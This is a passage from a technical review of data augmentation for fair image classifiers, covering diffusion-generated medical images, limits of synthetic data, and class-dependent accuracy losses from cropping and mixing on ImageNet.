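The generator makes a new image by starting with pure noise and repeatedly removing some of the noise that the network predicts. The description influences every prediction, so the image gradually comes to match it. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and many start from Stable Diffusion, a public model already trained on captioned images from the web.

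Developers usually strengthen the effect of the description. During training they sometimes leave it out, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When making images, they exaggerate the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

A larger $w$ gives more typical examples of the diagnosis, usually at the cost of variety.

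### Mixing and pretraining

There are two common ways to use the generated images. Developers can mix them with the real ones, so that the classifier minimizes

$$a\,R_{\text{real}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{generated}}$$

where $a$ is the fraction of real images and each $R$ is an average loss. Or they can pretrain the classifier on generated images and then fine-tune it on real ones, which gives the real images the last word where the generator was wrong.

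Adding generated images, like recoloring slides, can raise a rare group's share of the training data, so some of the benefit could come from rebalancing alone. The studies below mostly aim for equal shares, which are not necessarily best.

### Slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs

The approach became prominent with *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). When the researchers generated images for particular groups, they sampled each group equally often and kept the real frequency of each diagnosis. This made group and diagnosis unrelated in the generated images, so a classifier could not use one to predict the other there.

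| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator is told | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and sex, age or skin tone |
| Unlabeled images from the test populations | No | No | Yes |
| Generated share of the classifier's training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Relative gain out of domain | 48.5% (accuracy) | 5.2% (AUROC) | 63.5% (sensitivity to high-risk conditions) |

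Most of the gain on slides from the Camelyon17 data is not due to the generator. That gain is measured relative to a network trained with no augmentation, and the network that achieved it was trained on real images and color-altered generated ones. The gain at the test hospital was 3.2% relative to a network trained with ordinary color changes alone. Generated images helped more when labels were scarce. With only one to ten labeled patches from each of two training hospitals, they raised accuracy at familiar hospitals to a level that otherwise required 1,000.

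For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on images from Stanford and tested on the NIH collection. The AUROC gap between men and women at NIH shrank by 44.6%, even though they hadn't specified sex when generating images, so balancing the sexes can't explain the improvement. Results varied by condition, from a 21.1% gain for an enlarged heart to almost none for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

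The researchers trained the skin classifier on photographs taken in Hawaii and California, and limited one sex to at most 100 training images to create an under-represented group. Adding generated images raised sensitivity to three kinds of skin cancer by 27.3% on data similar to the training set and by 63.5% on Australian data. It also narrowed the gap between the sexes. Oversampling the under-represented group's real images narrowed this gap only slightly, so rebalancing was not the main cause of the improvement.

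But the skin generator had trained on unlabeled photographs from Australia and Colombia, where two of the tests took place, and the comparison classifiers had not. The advantage may come from access to those photographs rather than from generating images. On Camelyon17, pretraining on unlabeled slides replaced much of the benefit of stain jitter, so a classifier pretrained on the same unlabeled skin photographs would have been a fairer comparison.

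Dermatologists judged about half of the generated skin images to be good enough for a diagnosis, and their first diagnosis matched the requested condition in 56% of cases. Another panel scored 54% on real photographs of the same eight conditions.

### Chest X-rays from five institutions

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) describes RoentGen-v2, which generates X-rays from a patient's age, sex and race and the summary of a radiology report. The researchers built it by adapting Stable Diffusion on about 68,000 X-rays from MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. For each report in the training set, they requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

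Other networks checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race. The software discarded a request after three failed retries. This happened to 9.4% of requests, nearly always because the image didn't match the requested race. The final 565,154 images include 97,903 of Asian patients, for whom there were only 2,452 real images. Each of the other three groups has about 156,000 generated images, so the check removed the most images from the group with the fewest real examples.

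The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on real MIMIC images alone, on a mixture, or on generated images followed by real ones.

| Test data | Real only | Mixed | Pretrained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

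Pretraining worked best on every dataset, although it barely beat mixing on CheXpert. It raised AUROC by a relative 7.3% on average across the four outside datasets. The fairness gap, the AUROC difference between the best and worst groups, shrank by an average of 16.0% out of domain.

The results behind that average vary widely. The gap between age-and-sex groups fell by 25.4% on CheXpert and 20.0% on NIH but grew by 6.8% on PadChest, from 0.295 to 0.315. On MIMIC, which comes from the hospital that supplied the training data, pretraining improved results for seven of the eight sex-and-race groups, but the gap between groups stayed at 0.149. The group that did not improve was Asian women, who had few real images for either the generator or the classifier.

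Moroianu and colleagues got a different result when they compared how often the classifier wrongly reported "no finding" in each group. On MIMIC, the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates fell from 0.260 to 0.210 for sex-and-race groups, and it fell on PadChest too. These rates depend on a threshold as well as on how well the classifier ranks patients, which may be why the two measures differ.

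The study does not show whether balancing the groups mattered. The baseline was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, while the other classifier was first pretrained on half a million generated chest X-rays. A third classifier, pretrained on the same number of generated X-rays but with MIMIC's original group proportions, would separate the effect of balance from the effect of extra pretraining on chest X-rays.

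### Balanced and unbalanced pretraining on CT scans

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize COVID-19 in chest CT scans and tested them on ten groups defined by sex and age. They generated 2,000 image slices for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, 40,000 in all. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

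| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 58,499 real slices mixed with generated ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real slices mixed with generated ones | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Generated slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The last two rows use almost the same data, but the worst group scores more than three times as high with pretraining as with the mixture. In the mixture, generated slices outnumber real ones by 80 to 1, so the few real slices can hardly correct the generator's mistakes. With pretraining, only the real slices determine the final adjustments to the model.

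Models pretrained on generated slices with the real data's group proportions scored about 0.12 lower than models pretrained on a balanced generated set, no matter how many real slices they then trained on. They never matched models trained on real data alone. Balance therefore seems to matter, though the balanced set also has equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every group, which may explain part of the difference.

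The classifier in the last row used only 1% of its real training set, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a hundredfold saving in real data. But the generator was trained on 62,829 other real slices, all labeled with sex, age and diagnosis. A hospital with only 585 labeled slices could not repeat the result unless someone else supplied the generator. Training a classifier directly on the real slices used to train the generator would show whether generating images added anything to them.

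It is also unclear how well the generator followed requests for age. A separate classifier recognized the requested sex in about 85% of the images but the requested age group in only 33–37%. Random guessing among the five age groups would be right 20% of the time.

### When the generator itself is weak on rare groups

A generator has the same problem with rare groups as a classifier does. In the MIMIC training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have 47 to 92 images each, from as few as 26 patients. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the imbalanced generator problem.

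RoentGen-v2 puts the patient's attributes and the medical findings into a single text prompt. CompDiff encodes age, sex and race separately and trains each code so that the attribute can be identified from it. The generator can then combine what it learned about patients over 80, Asian patients and women, even if no patient in the training data was all three.

To test this, the researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and had the models generate images of them. They measured how far the statistics of the generated images were from those of real images of the same combination. CompDiff came closest on average in all 16, ahead of RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, a method that adjusts the training loss across groups. Its lead over FairDiffusion was less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Two radiologists who did not know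 the source of each image rated realism from 1 to 5. CompDiff averaged 4.17, FairDiffusion 4.13, RoentGen-v2 2.36 and real images 4.92.

Combining attributes works only if the appearance of the combination can be predicted from the individual attributes. If a disease looked unusual only in elderly Asian women, a generator could not learn that appearance from images of other patients.

The researchers also pretrained classifiers on images from CompDiff or RoentGen-v2, fine-tuned them on real X-rays and compared AUROC for the group that scored lowest with RoentGen-v2. That group did better with CompDiff in 84% of comparisons by sex, 88% by race and 72% by age. This shows that a better generator helps the weakest group, but not how much either generator improves on real data alone. CompDiff's average advantage was small; for classifiers trained only on generated images, it was 0.011 on MIMIC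 and 0.009 on CheXpert.

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the generator's training in three other ways. It shows the generator rare combinations of group and disease more often, penalizes it for making different classes look alike, and uses physicians' choices between pairs of images to steer it toward the correct signs of disease. The table gives results for skin photographs, where dark skin makes up 10.6% of the data. The detection gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognizes a disease that is present, and the prediction gap is the difference in how often it predicts a disease at all.

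| Added images | Detection gap | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 18.22 |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 8.19 | 25.04 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.52 | 8.13 |
| FairGen | 2.70 | 4.51 |

Images from the plain generator widened both gaps. FairGen narrowed them, but its pipeline also reweights examples when it trains the classifier, so the improvement may not come from the images alone. On chest X-rays, AUROC for men, the group with the lower score, rose from 0.71 with the baseline to 0.74, close to the 0.76 for women. On datasets from other sources, FairGen did well on only some fairness measures.

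General-purpose generators have produced similar gains. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) reports that adding generated ultrasound images of the neck arteries improved results for people aged 44 or under and 60 or over, the two age groups with the fewest participants.

### Why copies of the data add no information

The main objection is that a generator cannot know more about a group than its training data reveal. Let $\theta$ be the true facts about the group, $S$ the real images and $\tilde S$ the images from a generator trained only on $S$. Once $S$ is known, $\tilde S$ depends only on random numbers, so

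$$I(\theta;\, S, \tilde S) = I(\theta;\, S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. However many images the generator makes, the amount of information about the group stays the same.

A simple case shows the consequence. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average of some feature in a group, such as heart width, and has 50 real images. If the feature has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.141\sigma$. A generator that has learned the average from those 50 images then produces 950 more. The standard error for the combined set is

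$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{950}{1000^2}} \approx 0.145\sigma$$

which is slightly worse than before. Someone who treated all 1,000 images as real would calculate 0.032$\sigma$ and be far too confident.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers. In its theory, the generator's errors on the smallest group carry over to the classifier and can cancel the benefit of augmentation. In its experiments, augmentation performed worse under extreme imbalance.

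A generator can also copy misleading correlations. If most X-rays of one group came from a portable machine, the generator will tend to produce portable-machine images when asked for that group, and training on more of them will reinforce the shortcut. Requesting equal numbers of images for every combination of group and diagnosis breaks the link between group and diagnosis, but not between group and machine. Gaps widened with plain Stable Diffusion images, which shows that generated data can make disparities worse, although that experiment does not identify the cause.

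Even correct images may do little to improve the classifier. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) finds that generated images do not consistently beat AugMix, a generic augmentation that blends several distorted versions of a picture. The generated images that best matched the real data and showed the right content tended to be easier to classify than real ones. Ktena and colleagues also found that their generated images were unusually typical. Experts had labeled only five of more than 15,000 real skin images as melanoma with high confidence, but the generator could produce many clear-cut melanomas. They think this may be one reason the classifier was robust, but a classifier may most need a rare group's difficult cases.

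### What outside data can add

The equation limits how much information the data contain, but a classifier can still learn to use that information better. Flipping a photograph adds no information about the world either, yet it often improves accuracy because it discourages memorization. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) studies generators that learn only from the classifier's own training set. The generated images helped most when classifiers could detect little difference between generated and real data and the original classifier still had room to improve. When the difference was large, the images helped little or did harm.

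The equation also stops applying once the generator learns from something else. If it trains on an outside source $E$ as well, the limit becomes

$$I(\theta;\, S, \tilde S) \le I(\theta;\, S, E)$$

and the right-hand side can be larger than $I(\theta; S)$. Most of the generators above had such a source. RoentGen-v2 learned from the wording of radiology reports and from Stable Diffusion's web pictures, the CT generator from tens of thousands of additional image slices, and the skin generator from unlabeled photographs of the test populations. How much each source reveals about a particular rare group is another matter. Web pictures probably say little about how pneumonia looks in women over 80.

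Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, turn this argument into two criteria. The source of the generated images must contain relevant information about the target population that the training set lacks. The developer also needs labeled test data from that population to tell whether augmentation helped or hurt. They note that a few hundred labeled examples may be enough for this test, while training would need thousands.

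Kulynych and colleagues credit the success of Ktena and colleagues to outside data, including unlabeled images from the deployment setting. This explanation fits the skin experiment but not the chest X-ray experiment. In the latter, the generator's only data beyond the classifier's own were Stanford X-rays with uncertain labels. It used no images from NIH, yet AUROC at NIH rose by 5.2%. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that generated images can regularize a model without adding new information, and this may be an example. Their first criterion should therefore be treated as a warning rather than a strict rule. The second criterion has no such exception, and it is hard to meet for a group with 26 patients.

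### Testing on generated images

Some researchers propose to fill that gap with generated test images. In the CompDiff study, the ordinary test set had only 6 to 47 real images for each of the nine rarest combinations. AUROC estimates from those images differed from estimates on a larger real reference set by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.023 for estimates from CompDiff images. For the nine most common combinations, real images gave more accurate estimates (off by 0.010, against 0.038 for generated images). In the CT study too, generated slices gave better estimates only for groups with fewer than about 1,500 real test slices.

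Developers still need real data. The researchers needed a large real reference dataset to know that the generated estimates were close. If a generator misrepresents a group and a developer uses its images to both train and test a classifier, the classifier may pass the test by learning the generator's mistakes.

In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a generator is trained on the wrong dataset. They trained one model to turn daytime wildlife photographs into nighttime ones and another to do the same for driving scenes, then swapped the models. Night looks different in the two datasets because wildlife cameras mostly switch to gray infrared pictures, while driving scenes stay in color and become dark with glaring lights.

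The generated images served only as test data. Each cell has two scores, the first for a model trained on daytime images and the second for a model trained on day and night images. The wildlife score is F1 for deciding whether a photograph contains an animal, and the driving score is mean average precision for detecting objects.

| Night test images | Wildlife cameras | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.07, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.41 |
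| From the dataset's own generator | 0.10, 0.45 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| From the other dataset's generator | 0.28, 0.34 | 0.37, 0.41 |

On wildlife photographs, the matching generator closely reproduced the real results. The mismatched generator made the daytime classifier's performance at night look four times as good as it was and hid most of the benefit of training on night images. On driving scenes, replacing the matching generator with the mismatched one made almost no difference, even though the mismatched images scored lower than unaltered daytime images on a standard measure of similarity to real night scenes. Similarity scores therefore don't reliably predict whether a generator will transfer.

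Hashemi and colleagues did not train on the swapped images, and they suggest that a poor match with real images matters less in training than in testing. Still, the wildlife result shows that an alteration can be named for the right condition and change the image in the wrong way. Before using an existing generator for "night", "elderly" or "dark skin", a developer should compare its output with real images of that group from the place where the classifier will work, and check that a trained classifier scores about the same on both.

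## Class-by-class results: where augmentation lowers accuracy

An augmentation can raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on part of the data, as impulse responses did for recordings from the main microphone. Measuring these losses by group requires group labels, which many datasets lack. Class labels are always available, so researchers have studied the losses most closely by class. They train the same network with and without an augmentation, or with increasing augmentation strength, and compare each class's accuracy.

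### Stronger crops on ImageNet

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured how random cropping affects accuracy on each class. Random cropping cuts a random rectangle out of each training photograph, resizes it and keeps the label. The rectangle covers at least a fraction $s$ of the image, so a smaller $s$ means stronger augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $s$ ranging from 100%, which keeps the whole image, down to 8%, the usual default, and averaged the results of 20 networks per setting.

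Average accuracy rose as the crops got stronger, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". The losses also carried over to another task. The researchers froze the networks' features and fitted a new final classifier to iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 species. On one class, accuracy was 70% with features trained without crops and 30% with features trained with them. That class is an extreme case, since the researchers could choose it from all 10,000.

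Few classes lost this much accuracy. For 26 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped, at 99% confidence. Chance alone could produce about ten such rejections. With ConvNeXt, a newer network, the test rejected the hypothesis for no classes.

Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights and does not alter images, also affects classes unevenly. With ResNet-50, it failed the same test as cropping for 153 classes.

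### How a crop makes a label wrong

Balestriero and colleagues also tested trained networks on crops of different sizes. On average, the networks began to fail when less than about 30% of the image remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Tolerance of color jitter and erased patches also varied by class, but the researchers did not train networks with either augmentation.

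Their theorem explains why this matters. Let $f^*$ give the correct label for any image and let $T$ be the alteration. If a network $f$ fits every altered training image perfectly, and some alteration changes the correct label, then

$$f(T(x)) = y \neq f^*(T(x))$$

for that image, so the network has learned something false. The theorem does not establish that the network will misclassify ordinary photographs. That happens only if the damaged crops resemble real images of another class.

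For example, suppose photographs labeled "mortarboard" show graduates in a cap and gown, while those labeled "academic gown" show only the gown. The cap is then the only part that separates the classes. Let there be 100 photographs of each, and let 40% of the crops from the mortarboard photographs cut off the cap. In one pass through the data, the network sees 100 plain gowns labeled "academic gown" and 40 labeled "mortarboard". The lowest loss comes from matching these frequencies, so it learns to give a plain gown a probability of

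$$\frac{100}{100+40} \approx 71\%$$

of being an academic gown, down from 100% without crops. With 300 mortarboard photographs the figure would be 100/220 ≈ 45%, and the network would call a plain gown a mortarboard.

The numbers above are invented, but networks do confuse these two classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that strong crops raised the fraction of gown photographs classified as mortarboards by 18.4 percentage points. They illustrate the problem with a crop that shows only the cap but keeps the label "academic gown". That crop should produce the reverse error, mortarboards classified as gowns, but in their results this error was less frequent with the strongest crops than with some weaker ones.

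The example also shows why a class with fewer images is more vulnerable. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were among the classes that cropping hurt most, compared with at most 10% of all classes.

Two other studies support the explanation that crops make labels wrong. *Label Refinery* (2018) used a trained network to relabel each crop, and small networks benefited from crops that would otherwise have lowered their accuracy. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) used photographs of several objects in which only one was labeled. Cropping lowered accuracy with one training loss but raised it with two others. The paper attributes the drop to crops that cut out the labeled object.

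Augmentation can also destroy useful evidence when every label stays correct, as the collapse under strong consistency penalties on Waterbirds suggests.

### What remains after correcting the test labels

Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label. Among those that show a mortarboard or an academic gown, about half show both, so a prediction scored as an error is often correct. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with reassessed labels, for which human annotators had approved every plausible class. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of these classes.

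In the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels, the average drop was 5 points with those labels but only 1 point with the new ones. Label problems therefore account for about four fifths of the loss in these classes. For barn spiders, the strongest crops gave the highest accuracy under the new labels.

Thirty-seven classes still lost more than 4 points of accuracy, down from 83, and none lost more than 11. These counts compare the default crops with the best of ten settings for each class, so chance differences make the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

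The researchers then sorted the confusions that strong crops had made more common. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Percentage of confusions | Example | Increase with strong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan classified as wok | 3.4 points |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown classified as mortarboard | 18.4 points |
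| Nearly identical classes | 16% | "Sunglass" classified as "sunglasses" | 13.0 points |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel classified as pillow | 4.4 points |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is harmless, but confusing a frying pan with a wok is a real error that remains even with better test labels.

Other augmentations had similar effects. Adding color jitter to the strongest crops raised ResNet-50's average accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered accuracy on a significant number of classes. Stronger RandAugment raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points.

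### Changing the augmentation for particular classes

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping had harmed, those classes still lost accuracy as the crops on all the other classes got stronger. The researchers concluded that augmenting most of the data biases the model on every class.

Kirichenko and colleagues give a more specific explanation. In the example, the misleading images are crops of mortarboard photographs, so leaving the gown photographs whole does not remove them. The developer has to weaken the crops on mortarboards. The researchers looked for the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as crops got stronger. For each such class $l$, they chose the crop setting

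$$s_l = \arg\min_s \big(FP_l(s) + FN_l(s)\big)$$

where $FP_l$ counts images of other classes that the network assigns to $l$, and $FN_l$ counts images of $l$ that it misses. Including $FN_l$ keeps the crops from becoming so weak that class $l$ itself suffers.

| Crops during training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
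| Mild for every class ($s$ = 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 wrongly predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Exempting the harmed classes from augmentation lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. Adjusting augmentation for the classes that the network confused them with recovered 2.4 points, nearly half of what mild crops for every class would recover, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The gain was at most 1.6 points with the reassessed labels. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose the classes and crop settings using the same images they used to measure accuracy.

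The adjustment has to come early. Fine-tuning a finished network with the new crops did not restore accuracy on the harmed classes.

### Mixing two images

CutMix works like mixup but pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead of blending them. Because both methods also mix the labels, they should cause fewer label errors. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that some classes still lose accuracy. They also tested DropMix, which leaves part of the training data unmixed. The table gives their ImageNet results, averaged over five networks per method.

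| Method | Average accuracy | Classes that lost accuracy | Average loss in those classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.9% | – | – |
| Mixup | 77.8% | 332 | 2.2 points |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 225 | 2.0 points |
| Mixup with 10% unmixed | 77.9% | 316 | 2.1 points |
| CutMix with 10% unmixed | 78.7% | 187 | 2.0 points |

The counts overstate the harm because they include any decrease in accuracy, and each class has only 50 test images. Two groups of identically trained networks would also differ on many classes, but the paper doesn't report how many.

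The effects were clearer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With one network, Mixup raised accuracy on beetles by 7.3 percentage points and lowered it on dolphins by 6.7. With another, CutMix lowered accuracy in 21 classes, by an average of 7.4 points. Leaving half the data unmixed reduced this to 12 classes, with an average drop of 2.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested a trained network on increasingly blended images. Classes that Mixup harmed usually became unrecognizable sooner than classes it helped. Labeling an image "half dolphin" is misleading if the dolphin is no longer visible at half strength.

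### Weighting classes as a two-player game

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (Jiang, Ban and Weng, 2024) changes how much each class counts in training, without changing the images. It describes training as a game in which one player trains the network to maximize weighted accuracy and the other shifts weight toward the classes with the lowest accuracy. The weights change much as they do in group DRO, with classes as groups and training accuracy in place of loss. After each pass through the data, the weight of a class at 50% accuracy grows by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the weight of a class at 90%. A minimum weight keeps the method from neglecting the easier classes.

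| | Worst tenth of classes, standard → game | Average, standard → game |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.6% → 56.4% | 75.2% → 75.7% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% → 36.7% | 70.3% → 69.6% |

On ImageNet with reassessed labels, most of the small gain disappears, and accuracy on the worst tenth rises only from 50.0% to 50.2%. Like group DRO, the method loses its effect once the network classifies every training image correctly.

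Jiang and colleagues argue that unequal accuracy across classes is a general problem that augmentation can worsen but does not create. Under standard training, cropping widened the gap between the best and worst classes by 0.5 to 1.0 points on four smaller datasets but narrowed it by 3.0 points on ImageNet. Individual classes can get worse even when this gap narrows, so the ImageNet result is consistent with the losses that Balestriero and colleagues found.

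### Could a crop erase small lesions?

The same mechanism could harm a group within a class. For example, a randomly positioned crop might be half as wide and half as high as a scan, with a lesion centered a quarter of the way in from the scan's left and top edges. The crop misses the lesion completely with probability $1 - 0.55^2 \approx 70\%$ if the lesion is 5% as wide and high as the scan, and $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ if it is 40% as wide and high.

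Every crop that misses the lesion is still labeled "diseased". The small lesion appears in only 30% of crops, and the large one in 81%. If the training data had equal numbers of healthy scans and scans with small lesions, the network would also learn to give tissue with no visible lesion a 41% probability of disease (0.70/1.70). The network could therefore learn much less about small lesions from cropping that is nearly harmless for large ones.

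This is an inference, and the opposite effect is also possible. A crop that keeps a small lesion enlarges it, which may help the network recognize lesions of different sizes.

The closest medical evidence compares tasks instead of lesion sizes. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) pretrained networks on unlabeled lung images by training them to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. Some crops removed the finding completely, but leaving out cropping still lowered AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86 for distinguishing two kinds of line artifact and from 0.85 to 0.70 for detecting fluid around the lungs. For diagnosing COVID-19, which depends on how several findings relate, a set of alterations without crops did best (0.84, against 0.78 and 0.71 for two sets with crops), though the sets also differed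 in other alterations.

Developers can avoid this loss of accuracy if they know which part of an image identifies its class. In small image patches of lymph node tissue, the features that reveal cancer are mainly in the central 32 by 32 pixels, so *Boosted EfficientNet* (2020) uses random crops that always keep this area.

### Harm measured by group

For ordinary photographs, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, provide measurements by group. Annotators marked how each of 50,000 ImageNet test images differs from typical images of its class, using 16 factors such as pose, lighting and a smaller object. For each factor, the researchers compute

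$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on images with the factor}}{\text{error rate on all images}}$$

Color jitter made networks more robust to unusual colors and brightness but less robust to unusual poses. Cropping helped with poses and partly visible objects but also affected how networks handled patterns, backgrounds and textures. The ratio of the error rate for one factor, such as unusual poses, to the overall error rate can rise even when errors on that factor do not. If the overall error rate falls from 25% to 24% while the rate for unusual poses stays at 20%, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

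Recent medical studies measure harm by patient group, but they add or reweight examples rather than alter them. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, added generated CT slices. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) simulated a minority group and tested upweighting, oversampling and SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones. All three improved AUROC for the minority when the predictors had a different relationship to the outcome in each group. When the relationship was the same, they only added noise, because the model could already learn it from the majority's examples.

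*Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) proposes setting augmentation strength separately for each combination of attributes, based on dataset statistics. The ImageNet results suggest a risk in this, since strong crops on one class caused errors in another. A developer who strengthens augmentation for a rare group should therefore also check accuracy on the groups that resemble it.

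## Large comparisons of methods, group definitions and group shares

Most of the studies so far test one augmentation on a few datasets. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and ran the best one three times, training more than 10,000 models. Only two of the methods, Mixup and LISA, change the content of the examples. Mixup blends random pairs, and LISA blends pairs chosen by label and domain. The others change the weights of examples, the loss or the final classifier.

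### Results with and without group labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over datasets. Without group labels, methods that need groups use the classes as groups. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the version of last-layer retraining tested here, refits the final layer on balanced validation data.

| Method | No group labels, 12 datasets | Group labels, 12 datasets | Group labels, 9 datasets |
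|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.9% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Mixup | 60.0% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| LISA | 60.0% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 66.2% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| Reweighting | 63.6% | 70.8% | 74.9% |

The last column leaves out three datasets for which the paper's summary figures do not match its detailed results. For standard training on the combined Boston and Stanford X-rays, for example, the summary figure is 50.1% but the detailed result is 0.0%. Excluding these datasets hardly changes the order of the methods.

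The results with group labels are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test data. Standard training doesn't use group labels, so its rise from 59.9% to 62.0% comes only from choosing the settings this way.

LISA needs group labels to identify examples from different domains. Without them, its scores equal Mixup's on all 12 datasets, so these results don't test selective mixing. With labels, LISA does far better than Mixup but no better than reweighting, which doesn't change the images. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of selective mixing comes from implicit resampling.

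Nearly half of DFR's average gain over standard training without labels comes from CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray collection. Standard training scored 41.7% there, Mixup 37.4% and DFR 75.8%. DFR also gained at least 10 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and the combined X-rays, but it did slightly worse than standard training on six of the other eight datasets.

The method reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for standard training, probably in part because it uses the validation images. In those images, each class appears equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. A similar method that refits the final layer with class-balanced sampling, but not on the validation images, reached 76.3%.

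### Which types of shift rebalancing helps with

Yang and colleagues also trained a network's features and then its final classifier, each with or without rebalancing. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, averaged over the datasets in which each type of shift dominates.

| Main type of shift | Rebalancing the features | Rebalancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
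| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When the type of bird is spuriously correlated with the background, a network usually learns some features of both, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. Refitting that layer can correct this. If patients of one group are rare in the training data, the network may never learn how disease looks in them, and refitting the final layer can't supply the missing features. If a group is absent, there are no examples of it to rebalance.

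Targeted augmentation could in principle help in these last two cases, but the benchmark includes no hand-designed version of it, such as pasting animals onto plausible backgrounds or varying the stain of a slide. The benchmark therefore can't be used to rank targeted augmentation against rebalancing, and Mixup's poor results are not evidence against targeted augmentation. A direct test would compare rebalancing, targeted augmentation and the two combined, with the same network and the same amount of tuning.

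Pretraining on more images improved the features too. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for one design of vision transformer.

| Images used for pretraining | Standard training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million labeled photographs | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| 14 million labeled photographs | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags | 82.7% | 87.5% |

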